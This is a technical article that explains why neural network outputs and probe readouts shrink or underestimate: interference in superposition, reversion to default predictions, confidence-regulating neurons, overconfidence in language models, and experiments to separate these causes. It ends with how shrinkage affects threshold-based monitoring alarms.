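Errors in the answer key could also flatten the response slope through regression dilution, because the key's values are on the horizontal axis. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the average error per question by about 5 percent, so errors in the key are unlikely to be the main cause of the flattening.

None of this establishes interference as the cause. In the study's closest attempt to manipulate interference, the researchers added random noise to the residual stream halfway through one 7-billion-parameter model. The error on 150 questions rose by about 0.54 powers of ten. But noise is a crude substitute for interference, and the study doesn't report whether it flattened the response slope. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning modes, so the slopes may not apply to models that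 work through a problem at length.

### Falling back on a default

A network's outputs can also move toward an average when its inputs look unlike its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compared networks' outputs with the constant prediction that minimizes the training loss. This constant plays the same role for a whole network as the default value does for a single missing feature.

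They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches of objects. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the models' outputs were to the best constant. The trend held for three loss functions and for convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

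The best constant prediction can be far from zero. One group of networks learned to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining. As an input becomes less familiar, the prediction for the correct class therefore moves from about 1 toward −3.5, and a network that chooses the option with the highest predicted reward declines to answer.

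Kang and colleagues examined the cause in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. The hidden activations for unfamiliar inputs were less aligned with the next layer's weights, so the signal weakened over successive layers. Biases do not depend on the input, so they came to dominate the output. The researchers also calculated that if the activations at a late layer were all zero, the networks' output would be close to the best constant.

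This shrinkage has a measured cause other than interference. In the networks with interfering features, training lowered a gain because that reduced the loss. Here the weights stay the same, and the signal weakens on inputs that were not part of the training loss. More interference could even make a network more confident, as in the example of clean and crowded inputs. Interference might still contribute when a network relies on related features to reinforce one another and an unfamiliar input disrupts their usual combination. The experiments did not track individual features, so they cannot test this.

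Kang and colleagues found that the pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which attackers design to cause errors. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that it holds for networks with many inputs, bounded outputs or normalization, which keeps activations within a limited range. Without these features, a network that predicts a quantity from a few inputs tends to diverge from the training average.

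Divergence can also produce large underestimates. Rocha and colleagues trained networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. With ReLU neurons, a network continues roughly along a straight line beyond 3, so it gives about 27 for x = 6 instead of 36. A network with GELU neurons gave about 1,100 for x = 200 instead of 40,000. Neither network was reverting to the best constant prediction for the training range, which is 3. These errors cannot come from other features, because there is only one input and one output. They occur because the networks learned the curve as a series of nearly straight pieces and cannot continue it.

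### Neurons that turn confidence down

Language models also contain neurons that shrink outputs during normal use. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies two kinds in the final layer. Entropy neurons increase the entropy of the model's predictions by spreading probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Token frequency neurons move each token's probability toward or away from its overall frequency.

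Entropy neurons act through the model's final normalization step. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Before it computes the logits, it divides the residual stream by the standard deviation of its values. An entropy neuron writes a large value along directions that hardly affect any logit directly. This increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the rest of the stream and all the logits with it.

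Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give the first token a probability of 87 percent. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 67 percent. It is still the most likely token, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activations and measured the effect on the loss, first with the divisor free to change and then with it held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it in some cases. They also found entropy neurons in four other families of models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

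One neuron in GPT-2 Small is an example of how this shrinkage can be useful. It slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. It also lowered the model's confidence when the input repeated a passage of 100 tokens, although repetition makes the next token easy to predict. Limiting the neuron to its average activation from the passage's first occurrence reduced the entropy of the model's predictions during the repetition by up to 70 percent.

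This is gain control, with one factor applied to every logit and adjusted to the input. A model could use it to make the adjustment that was impossible in the example of clean and crowded inputs. But a model needs lower confidence whenever the next token is uncertain, even without interference. In the repetition experiment, the neuron responded to attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that detect repeated text. Switching off three of these heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level during the first pass. Stolfo and colleagues did not measure interference.

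### Common and rare tokens

Token frequency neurons are more directly related to default values. If a language model had to make the same prediction in every context, it would minimize cross-entropy loss by assigning each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. In Pythia 410M, a model with public training data, Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions were closer to these frequencies.

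In their closest example, increasing one neuron's activity moved the model's predictions toward the token frequencies, but unexpectedly did so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The researchers inferred that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so moving back toward the default, the token frequencies, meant raising the probability of rare tokens.

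In 2022, LeBrun and colleagues reported that language models underestimate the probability of rare sequences. A bias against rare tokens could contribute to this, because a sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model underestimated the probability of each of 20 tokens by 5 percent, it would underestimate the probability of the whole sequence by 64 percent. But a rare sequence can also consist entirely of common words, and a bias against rare tokens in a model's final layer would not explain why the model underestimates the probability of that combination.

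Interference may help explain why language models are worse at predicting rare tokens. If the models give frequent features longer directions, as the small autoencoders in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* did, rare features would be more vulnerable to interference. But limited training data would also make a model worse at predicting rare tokens, and no one has yet separated the two explanations.

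### Overconfident answers

Entropy neurons lower confidence in the next token, but language models can still state far too much confidence in a whole answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two 3-billion-parameter models factual questions and had each rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 99. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, where 0 is perfect. On one set of questions, the error was 0.49 for a Qwen model and 0.57 for a Llama model.

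The researchers traced the high confidence to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and measured how the model's confidence changed. They focused on cases where confidence fell sharply, because these made it easier to find what had kept it high. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for each of the other two sets.

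Subtracting part of a typical "high confidence" signal from these ten components reduced the overconfidence. At half strength, the subtraction lowered the Qwen model's calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11. At slightly more than half strength, it lowered the Llama model's from 0.57 to 0.02. The improvement was smaller on multiple-choice questions.

The better calibration may have come partly from making the model's stated confidence less informative. When the researchers replaced the Llama components' outputs with fixed averages, the calibration error fell to 0.018, but the mean squared error of the stated confidence was 0.161. A model that was right 20 percent of the time and always stated 20 percent confidence would score about the same (0.16). Subtracting the signal at half strength gave a higher calibration error (0.063) but a lower mean squared error (0.146).

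A model can be overconfident and still show shrinkage. Zhao and colleagues found that the components respond to the model having given an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is correct, and suggest that they may create a high default confidence. A model that reports about 90 percent confidence whether its real chance of being correct is 20 or 80 percent has a response slope near zero. Its output is nearly constant, as for a feature that a network ignores, but much higher than the average. Squared error or cross-entropy would penalize such a constant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, may strengthen the high default.

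*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured the confidence that two commercial models stated before attempting a question and after answering it. The table also gives the AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Questions | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
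| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Ranking and calibration often diverge, as they did for probes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before answering had its best AUROC on logic, where its calibration was worst. GPT-5.4 had its lowest calibration error on trivia, where its confidence was least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

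Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by type. Hallucinated answers, which contained invented facts or misused theorems, had the highest average confidence, at 0.837 beforehand and 0.758 afterward. Part of this difference comes from how the categories were defined, since an answer counted as hallucinated if the model "confidently generated" false information, while answers that openly hedged counted as gaps in knowledge. Even so, both averages are far too high, because all of these answers were wrong.

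The models were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar facts. On 201 questions about local events in a Marathi-speaking Indian state, the calibration error of confidence stated before answering was 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Translating the English trivia into Marathi had changed the error by only 0.01 and 0.05, respectively. The local questions differed in other ways too, so Kale doesn't attribute the whole gap to local knowledge. Calibration error also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Still, the result gives no sign that stated confidence reverts to a sensible default, as the outputs did in many of Kang and colleagues' experiments.

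These results are not evidence for or against interference. A model's stated confidence is text it generates, and can differ from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer. Also, interference could either raise or lower confidence.

A linear probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct would avoid relying on the model's stated answers. Zhao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Orgad and colleagues, who found that language models contain more information about truthfulness than their answers reveal. This finding doesn't establish whether a probe's estimates have the right magnitude, because a probe could separate right answers from wrong ones well and still give probabilities much too close to 50 percent. Researchers would need the probe's response slope to detect shrinkage and its calibration slope to see whether the shrinkage was justified.

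### Crowding in the output layer

Interference must also be large enough to cause noticeable shrinkage. The output layer is a convenient place to look for interference because it has one direction for every token. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so most of these directions must overlap.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* measured the overlaps between token directions in four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. With every direction scaled to length 1, the average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Random directions would give the same average. In GPT-2 Small, this would make a typical overlap about 0.036.

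Each squared overlap is only 1/768, but one token's squared overlaps with the other 50,256 sum to about 65. The earlier formula would then give a best gain of 1/66, or about 0.015, but it assumes a linear readout that has to reproduce every feature's value under squared error. The output layer only has to produce good probabilities, and its logits pass through an exponential that makes small values matter much less.

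For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and every other token has a logit equal to 10 times its overlap with the correct one. Without overlaps, the correct token would have a probability of 30.5 percent. Random overlaps in 768 dimensions reduce it to 29.1 percent because, after exponentiation, a positive leak adds more to the other tokens' total than an equally large negative leak removes. Doubling the number of dimensions roughly halves this loss, giving a probability of 29.8 percent.

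The paper uses a similar argument to predict that the part of the loss due to crowding falls in proportion to 1/m, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Its power-law fit to the models' losses, with separate constants for the loss that does not depend on size, gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study the effects of scale, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

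These results fit the idea that interference contributes to the loss, but they don't prove it. Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and the paper allows that depth may explain part of the improvement. Other theories also predict that loss falls roughly as 1/m under some conditions. The analysis treats each token as a feature, although a model may represent many concepts that don't correspond to single tokens. Higher loss also doesn't mean more shrinkage. In the illustration, training could offset the lower probability by slightly raising the correct token's logit.

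### Overlap inside the network

Measurements inside the network are less certain, because researchers first have to decide what its features are. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. They trained one version without a penalty and three with increasingly strong penalties on squared overlaps between the feature directions. The version without a penalty had the most overlap, and its features did not become nearly perpendicular. Each increase in the penalty reduced the overlap further.

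The researchers then adapted the language model to work with each autoencoder. Its accuracy on a test of school mathematics did not differ significantly between the four versions, so at least some of the original overlap seems unnecessary for that task. But all the training was on mathematics problems, which involve a limited range of concepts. The overlaps are also properties of the autoencoder's dictionary, which may not match the features the original model used.

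Less overlap made it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. Miller and colleagues show mathematically why this should happen. If each feature is read along its own direction at full gain, changing one feature by δ adds errors to the other readings. The squares of these errors sum to δ²R, where R is the same sum of squared overlaps that determined the best gain. Miller and colleagues did not measure whether the language model's own readouts used lower gains when R was larger.

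### What clean neurons would imply

A dispute about neurons raises doubts about how much interference language models contain. In an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata draws one argument from InceptionV1, an early image network whose neurons helped convince researchers of superposition because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent were, although the model's size and training data stayed the same. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated concepts, these changes should not have been enough to separate them.

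Research on language models suggests something similar. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a computation through neurons can give as sparse an account as tracing it through the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons can be described briefly and their activity predicted.

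Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output, and their result corresponds more closely to the difference between alternating and simultaneous interference. In one example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, which suggests that simultaneous interference within single neurons is uncommon.

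Interference between neurons in the residual stream is a separate matter that depends on how many neurons are active together and how much their directions overlap.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, supplies some evidence on the first of these. The post extends a test by Tigges and colleagues, who kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the others to zero. They used a model that sends each token through a few selected groups of neurons. Keeping about 8 percent of the neurons in those groups raised the loss by just 2.9 percent. The post applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters.

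Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. More active neurons mean more possible sources of cross-talk, but larger models also have wider residual streams, which reduce the typical overlap between any two directions. Interference could therefore rise or fall with size, and the neuron count alone doesn't show which, because it doesn't measure the angles between the directions that the active neurons write to or how strongly each one writes.

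## Tests that separate the causes, and what correction costs

Measuring overlap or active neurons can show that interference is possible in a model. To show that interference shrinks an output, researchers have to change the interference and see whether the output changes with it. They also have to rule out other causes, several of which produce the same low slope.

### What each cause predicts

Each row of the table assumes that only one cause is at work.

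| Cause | Response to one feature driven alone | Change that should reduce the shrinkage | Change that should make little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain lowered by interference | Straight line, slope below 1 | Perpendicular directions | More training data |
| Threshold | Zero, then a rising line | Higher bias | Multiplying the output |
| L1 penalty | Zero, then a line a constant distance too low | Refitting without the penalty | Perpendicular directions |
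| Ridge penalty | Straight line, slope below 1 | Weaker penalty or more data | Perpendicular directions |
| Regression dilution in a probe | Slope below 1 in the probe, whatever the network's own output | Less noise or interference in the probe's training data | More data of the same kind |
| Weight decay or early stopping | Slope below 1, especially for rare features | Less decay or longer training | Perpendicular directions |
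| Missing information | Weak or flat | Inputs that supply the information | A more flexible readout |
| Learned habit of expressing confidence | Stated confidence hardly changes, though internal signals may | Different wording or different later training | Greater width |

Four of these causes produce a straight line with a slope below 1, so a plot of the response cannot distinguish them. Causes can also occur together. For example, interference may lead training to add a threshold, and it also dilutes any probe a researcher fits afterward.

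### Driving one feature

In a network with known features, a researcher can raise one feature from 0 to 1 in small steps while holding the others at zero, and record that feature's output at each step. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim obtained their slope of 0.81 this way. If the outputs form a straight line through zero, the shrinkage is not caused by a threshold or by the constant amount an L1 penalty subtracts.

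If the output stays at zero and then rises, the slope of the rising part helps to tell those two apart. An L1 penalty leaves the slope at 1, while in the trained pentagon it is 1.37.

If the output never leaves zero, the researcher should also record the sum that enters the ReLU. Samanta and colleagues did this in 100 networks they had trained to suppress feature B, which pointed in the opposite direction to feature A. In all of them, the sum still rose with B's strength. A rising sum behind a zero output points to a threshold, while a flat sum means the readout no longer responds to the feature.

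### Adding the other features

The next step is to hold the feature at one strength and switch on each of the others in turn. In the trained pentagon, a feature at 0.8 comes out at 0.81 on its own. Adding a neighboring feature at 0.5 raises the output to 1.03, and adding a feature on the far side instead lowers it to 0.26. Those two outputs average 0.64, which falls short of 0.8 by an amount that does not appear when the feature is tested alone.

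Because of the ReLU, the joint effect of adding two features may differ from the sum of their separate effects, so the researcher also needs to test combinations. These should resemble ordinary inputs, including any correlations between features. Samanta and colleagues found that their repaired readout for B had an AUROC of 0.946 at telling B alone from A alone, but 0.840 when unrelated features were also active.

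Researchers cannot do this in a language model, whose true features are unknown. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) offers a partial substitute called effective interference, which is the overlap of two learned features' directions multiplied by the average product of their activations. Two features with an overlap of 0.3 that are active together, at strength 1, on only 1 percent of inputs have an effective interference of 0.003. A pair with an overlap of 0.05 that is active together at the same strength on 20 percent of inputs has a higher value, 0.01, although its directions are much closer to perpendicular.

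The product is zero whenever either feature is off, so this measure omits leaks into inactive outputs. In a linear readout of sparse features, those leaks are the main reason to lower the gain. Low effective interference therefore does not rule out shrinkage caused by interference.

### Retraining with less overlap

Adding features to a trained network shows how they disturb an output, but not why training produced a particular gain. To find out, researchers have to train new networks with the same data, loss and number of steps, and change only how much the features overlap. If shrinkage remains when every feature has its own dimension, it must have another cause.

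Intermediate widths make the test stricter, because the theory predicts how far the slope should rise. For 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance and a linear readout, the average slope should be 0.5 in 50 dimensions, 0.75 in 75 and 1 in 100. Researchers could also give one feature its own dimension and leave the others to share the rest. Only that feature's slope should then rise to 1.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a related control on a version of their network that first places the 100 inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions. When they retrained it with a readout that exactly cancels this overlap, the loss changed by less than 1 percent, so most of the harmful interference must arise in the shared neurons. They did not report whether the slope changed.

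Researchers could run a similar test on more realistic data with a classifier, because its last layer has one known direction for each class. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varies how much these directions overlap by inserting a narrow layer just before the last one. The paper studies attacks, but the same networks would also suit a study of shrinkage. It also reports that training with a penalty on weights can make class directions overlap even without the narrow layer, so researchers should measure the overlap at every width.

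Changing how often features are active helps to separate interference from weight decay. With a linear readout, the best gain is the same at any sparsity, and with a ReLU, sparser features usually shrink less. Weight decay has the opposite effect. Suppose an autoencoder without biases gives a feature its own dimension and uses the same direction to store and read it. The gain g is then the squared length of the direction. If active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and weight decay adds λ times the squared length to the loss, training minimizes

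(1 − g)²p/3 + λg

The best gain is 1 − 3λ/(2p), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.001, it is 0.99 at p = 0.2, about 0.93 at p = 0.02, and 0.25 at p = 0.002. Shrinkage that grows as features become rarer therefore suggests weight decay, although noise from outside the features can have the same effect.

Switching off weight decay can also change the directions, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found, which confounds the test. Freezing the directions and retraining only the readout without decay is safer. To test for early stopping, the researcher can measure the slope at several points in training. If the slope has stopped rising well before the end, training longer is unlikely to help.

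### Refitting the readout

A refit keeps the activations fixed and changes only the readout, so it takes much less compute than retraining the network. If the response slope rises after a refit without the L1 or ridge penalty, the penalty caused at least part of the shrinkage. When the true strengths are unknown, the norm ratio alone is not enough to measure the shrinkage.

Statisticians can test for regression dilution with SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation). They add more noise on purpose, measure how the bias grows, and extrapolate back to zero noise, as *Estimating the True Effect Size Distribution with SIMEX* (2026) describes.

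For example, suppose a feature has a variance of 1 and its readings contain noise with a variance of 0.5. The fitted slope is 0.67. Adding more noise with a variance of 0.5 lowers the slope to 0.5, and doing so again lowers it to 0.4. A quadratic curve through these three slopes reaches 0.9 at zero noise, but the correct value is 1. The paper also found that quadratic extrapolation worked poorly in its own application.

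SIMEX usually requires a known noise variance, as *Scalar-on-function regression with measurement error in the functional regressors* (2026) notes. LatentNN has the same requirement. Without that variance, a researcher can see the slope fall but does not know how far back to extrapolate. The researcher should first remove any ridge penalty, because it flattens the slope in the same way as noise.

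### Inputs that lack the feature

Testing a repair on inputs that lack the feature can show that it is false. When Samanta and colleagues tried to revive the suppressed output for B, restoring its old bias gave a mean squared error of 0.223 on inputs that contained B, and taking the absolute value of the score gave 0.229. On inputs without B, restoring the bias gave an error of 0.001, while taking the absolute value gave 0.912. With the absolute value, the network gave B an average output of 0.77 even on an empty input.

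Researchers should report errors separately for inputs with and without the feature, and measure ranking as well as magnitude. If the AUROC is high but the response slope is low, the signal is present but on the wrong scale. A lowered gain, a penalty or regression dilution could produce this pattern, but missing information alone could not.

If the AUROC is also low, a threshold may be hiding the signal, or the readout may be too simple. The researcher can restore the bias and then try a more flexible probe. If both fail, it is more likely that the hidden vector lacks the information, but a failed probe cannot prove this. In a network with known features, finding two inputs that have different values of the feature but the same hidden vector would prove it.

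A different comparison tests whether the error comes from how the model habitually expresses confidence. The researcher trains a probe to predict whether an answer is correct, calibrates it on separate questions, and compares its estimates with the model's stated confidence. If the probe's estimates rise and fall with the model's accuracy while the stated confidence stays near 90 percent, the model's activations contain information about correctness that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Interference alone would not explain that gap.

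### Which tests need known features

Measuring the response slope requires knowing the feature's true strength, not just whether it is present. Researchers can add a vector to a language model's activations and increase its length, but they do not know which length corresponds to a feature at full strength.

Sparse autoencoder features do not fully solve the problem. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A test could therefore give a clear result for a learned direction that the model does not use.

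Retraining a large model at several widths takes a lot of compute, and the wider model may learn different features. Other tests need only labels: refitting a probe, comparing inputs with and without a labeled property, measuring AUROC, and comparing a probe's output with the model's stated confidence. These tests can identify a penalty, a poor scale or a habit of expression as a cause of underestimation, but they cannot show that the model's training lowered a gain because of interference.

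### Comparing learned weights with ideal ones

Shrinkage can also be studied in the connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) did this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by calculating what they call virtual weights, which measure how strongly a feature affects each output after passing through a crowded layer. In the 2022 autoencoder, these weights form the matrix U = WᵀW. A feature's weight to its own output is its gain, and its weights to other outputs are leaks.

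Their first network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, with p = 0.02. They stopped training early because the resulting weights looked more like those of a real language model. They also trained a second copy from a different random start. In both networks, the weights from each feature to its own output were clearly positive, but the leaks in one network were unrelated to the leaks in the other.

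In their second network, each output had to combine several inputs:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The network mapped 128 inputs to 128 outputs through only 16 dimensions. The features formed eight blocks of 16. Each entry of A within a block was nonzero with probability 0.1, and entries outside the blocks were zero. Each input was active with probability 0.3, and every entry of v was −0.1. Useful and harmful weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not have separated them.

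Olah and colleagues give two main definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between the learned weights and the ideal weights the network would have if it could train every virtual weight freely. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if removing it alone raises the loss by more than a small amount, set at 0.0001 in their tests.

The definitions treat shrinkage differently. For the earlier pair of opposite features in one dimension, now with zero mean and variance 1, the best linear readout for feature 1 gives the two features weights of 0.5 and −0.5, while the ideal weights are 1 and 0.

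| Virtual weights for output 1 | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5, as learned | 0.5 |
| 0 and −0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0, after further training | 0 |

Under the second definition, the weight on feature 1 is real, because removing it raises the error, and the weight on feature 2 is interference. But deleting the interference leaves the output at half strength. Training had kept the gain at 0.5 to limit cross-talk, and with the cross-talk gone, further training would raise it to 1. Under the first definition, the missing 0.5 is also part of the interference.

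Olah and colleagues suggest in a footnote that fine-tuning the expanded model, which has a separate weight for every pair of features, may "undo shrinkage", and they refer to their plot of learned against ideal weights. Such a comparison also has to include the biases, because the trained pentagon's active outputs are too low on average even though its gain of 1.37 is above the ideal value of 1.

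The note presents its results as preliminary, like experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and advises low confidence in all its claims. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later replicated part of it in *Matryoshka attribution*. They reproduced the behavior of the second network, but reliably only when they froze the weights leading into the narrow layer. They then ranked the virtual weights with a learned method. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, which fits the idea that some of the learned weights were harmful.

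*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines a one-layer language model trained on text and code for interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson wrote out the model's connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, which turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affected predictions, it made them worse. This example does not depend on a sparse autoencoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

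Removing the 70 percent of virtual weights with the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by about 0.01, from about 3.4. But in a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped on average, so removing interference did not leave a small set of connections to interpret.

Turner and colleagues used the second definition, so they did not test whether the helpful weights were too small. A follow-up could separately train the roughly 21 million direct weights from tokens and positions to outputs and check whether the helpful ones grow. It would also need to train the original model for longer as a control, because that model's loss was still falling when training stopped. If the same weights grew in the control, early stopping would partly explain their low values.

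### What a correction costs

A correction can make a shrunken output larger but less accurate. The table shows the results of four corrections to the trained pentagon on inputs with one active feature. The error is the sum of the squared errors of all five outputs.

| Correction | Average output for an active feature | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.0158 |
| Multiply every output by 1.16 | 0.50 | 0.0238 |
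| Reset the bias to zero | 0.68 | 0.1651 |
| Relabel the outputs with a curve | 0.45 | 0.0098 |
| Use a decoder that picks one feature | 0.50 | 0 |

Rescaling gives the right average but raises the error by half, because it enlarges the leaks and exaggerates strong features further. Resetting the bias is far worse, because it lets the leaks back in. Resetting worked better for Samanta and colleagues, whose penalty had pushed the bias too low. But they had a saved copy of the earlier bias, which most users of a model would not have.

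Relabeling is a simple form of recalibration. Here it treats outputs up to 0.14 as zero, because a leak can be that large, and replaces any larger output y with (y + 0.28)/1.37. True values above about 0.31 are then recovered exactly, and smaller ones become zero. This removes more than a third of the error, but finding the correction requires inputs with known values.

The last decoder finds the feature whose direction is closest to the hidden vector and measures the vector along it. It is perfect here only because one feature is active at a time. If two neighboring features are both active at 1, it outputs about 1.3 for one and zero for the other. A more general nonlinear decoder can search for combinations of features, but it needs more computation.

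Refitting without the penalty is the natural correction for a sparse autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty or a probe trained with a strong ridge penalty. It can lower the error in both cases, though the ridge penalty also protects the probe against overfitting when there are few examples. Refitting would not help the pentagon, because it was trained without a penalty.

### An alarm with a fixed threshold

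Monitoring systems often flag an input for review when a probe's score exceeds a threshold. Shrinkage can make these systems miss most of the inputs they should flag, even if the probe ranks inputs as well as before.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 when present, and interference adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The operator sets the alarm threshold at 0.7. Later, a new version of the probe multiplies every score, including the noise, by 0.6.

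| Score | Threshold | Inputs with the feature that trigger the alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 93% | 0.02% |
| Multiplied by 0.6 | 0.7 | 20% | Almost none |
| Multiplied by 0.6 | 0.42 | 93% | 0.02% |
| Multiplied by 0.6, then divided by 0.6 | 0.7 | 93% | 0.02% |

The last two rows describe the same alarm, because multiplying the score and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision. Shrinkage matters here only because the operator changed one without changing the other.

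When interference increases, rescaling the scores cannot improve the trade-off between detections and false alarms, because the scores separate inputs with the feature from those without it less well. If the noise doubles to a standard deviation of 0.4 and the score keeps its full gain, the original threshold catches 77 percent of inputs with the feature and gives 4 percent false alarms. Raising the threshold to 1.4 brings false alarms back to 0.02 percent but catches only 16 percent of inputs with the feature.

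An operator can avoid the scale problem by setting the threshold from the scores of inputs that lack the feature. Samanta and colleagues used the 99th percentile of those scores, which shrinks along with them. The operator then has to check the false alarm rate after every change to the model. In the example, a threshold set for 1 percent false alarms would give about 100 alarms on 10,000 inputs without the feature. After the scores shrink to 0.6 times their original size, the same threshold would usually give one or none, so an unusually low false alarm rate can be a sign of shrinkage.

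*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) supports checking at the threshold in use. The paper studies probes that stay fixed while the language model beneath them is updated. Measuring the false-alarm rate on trusted harmless prompts detected most of the damaging updates, while a check on ranking missed most of them. A general check for changes in the data also caught most of the damaging ones, but it raised an alarm for about half of the harmless updates.

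The inputs used for recalibration also have to match those the system will receive. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that 10 percent of the scores on one collection of text exceeded it. The rate stayed at 10 percent on new text from the same collection, but it was 3.8 percent on answers with many numbers and 12.7 percent on chat instructions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, so a threshold chosen using only short, single messages may not hold for those inputs.
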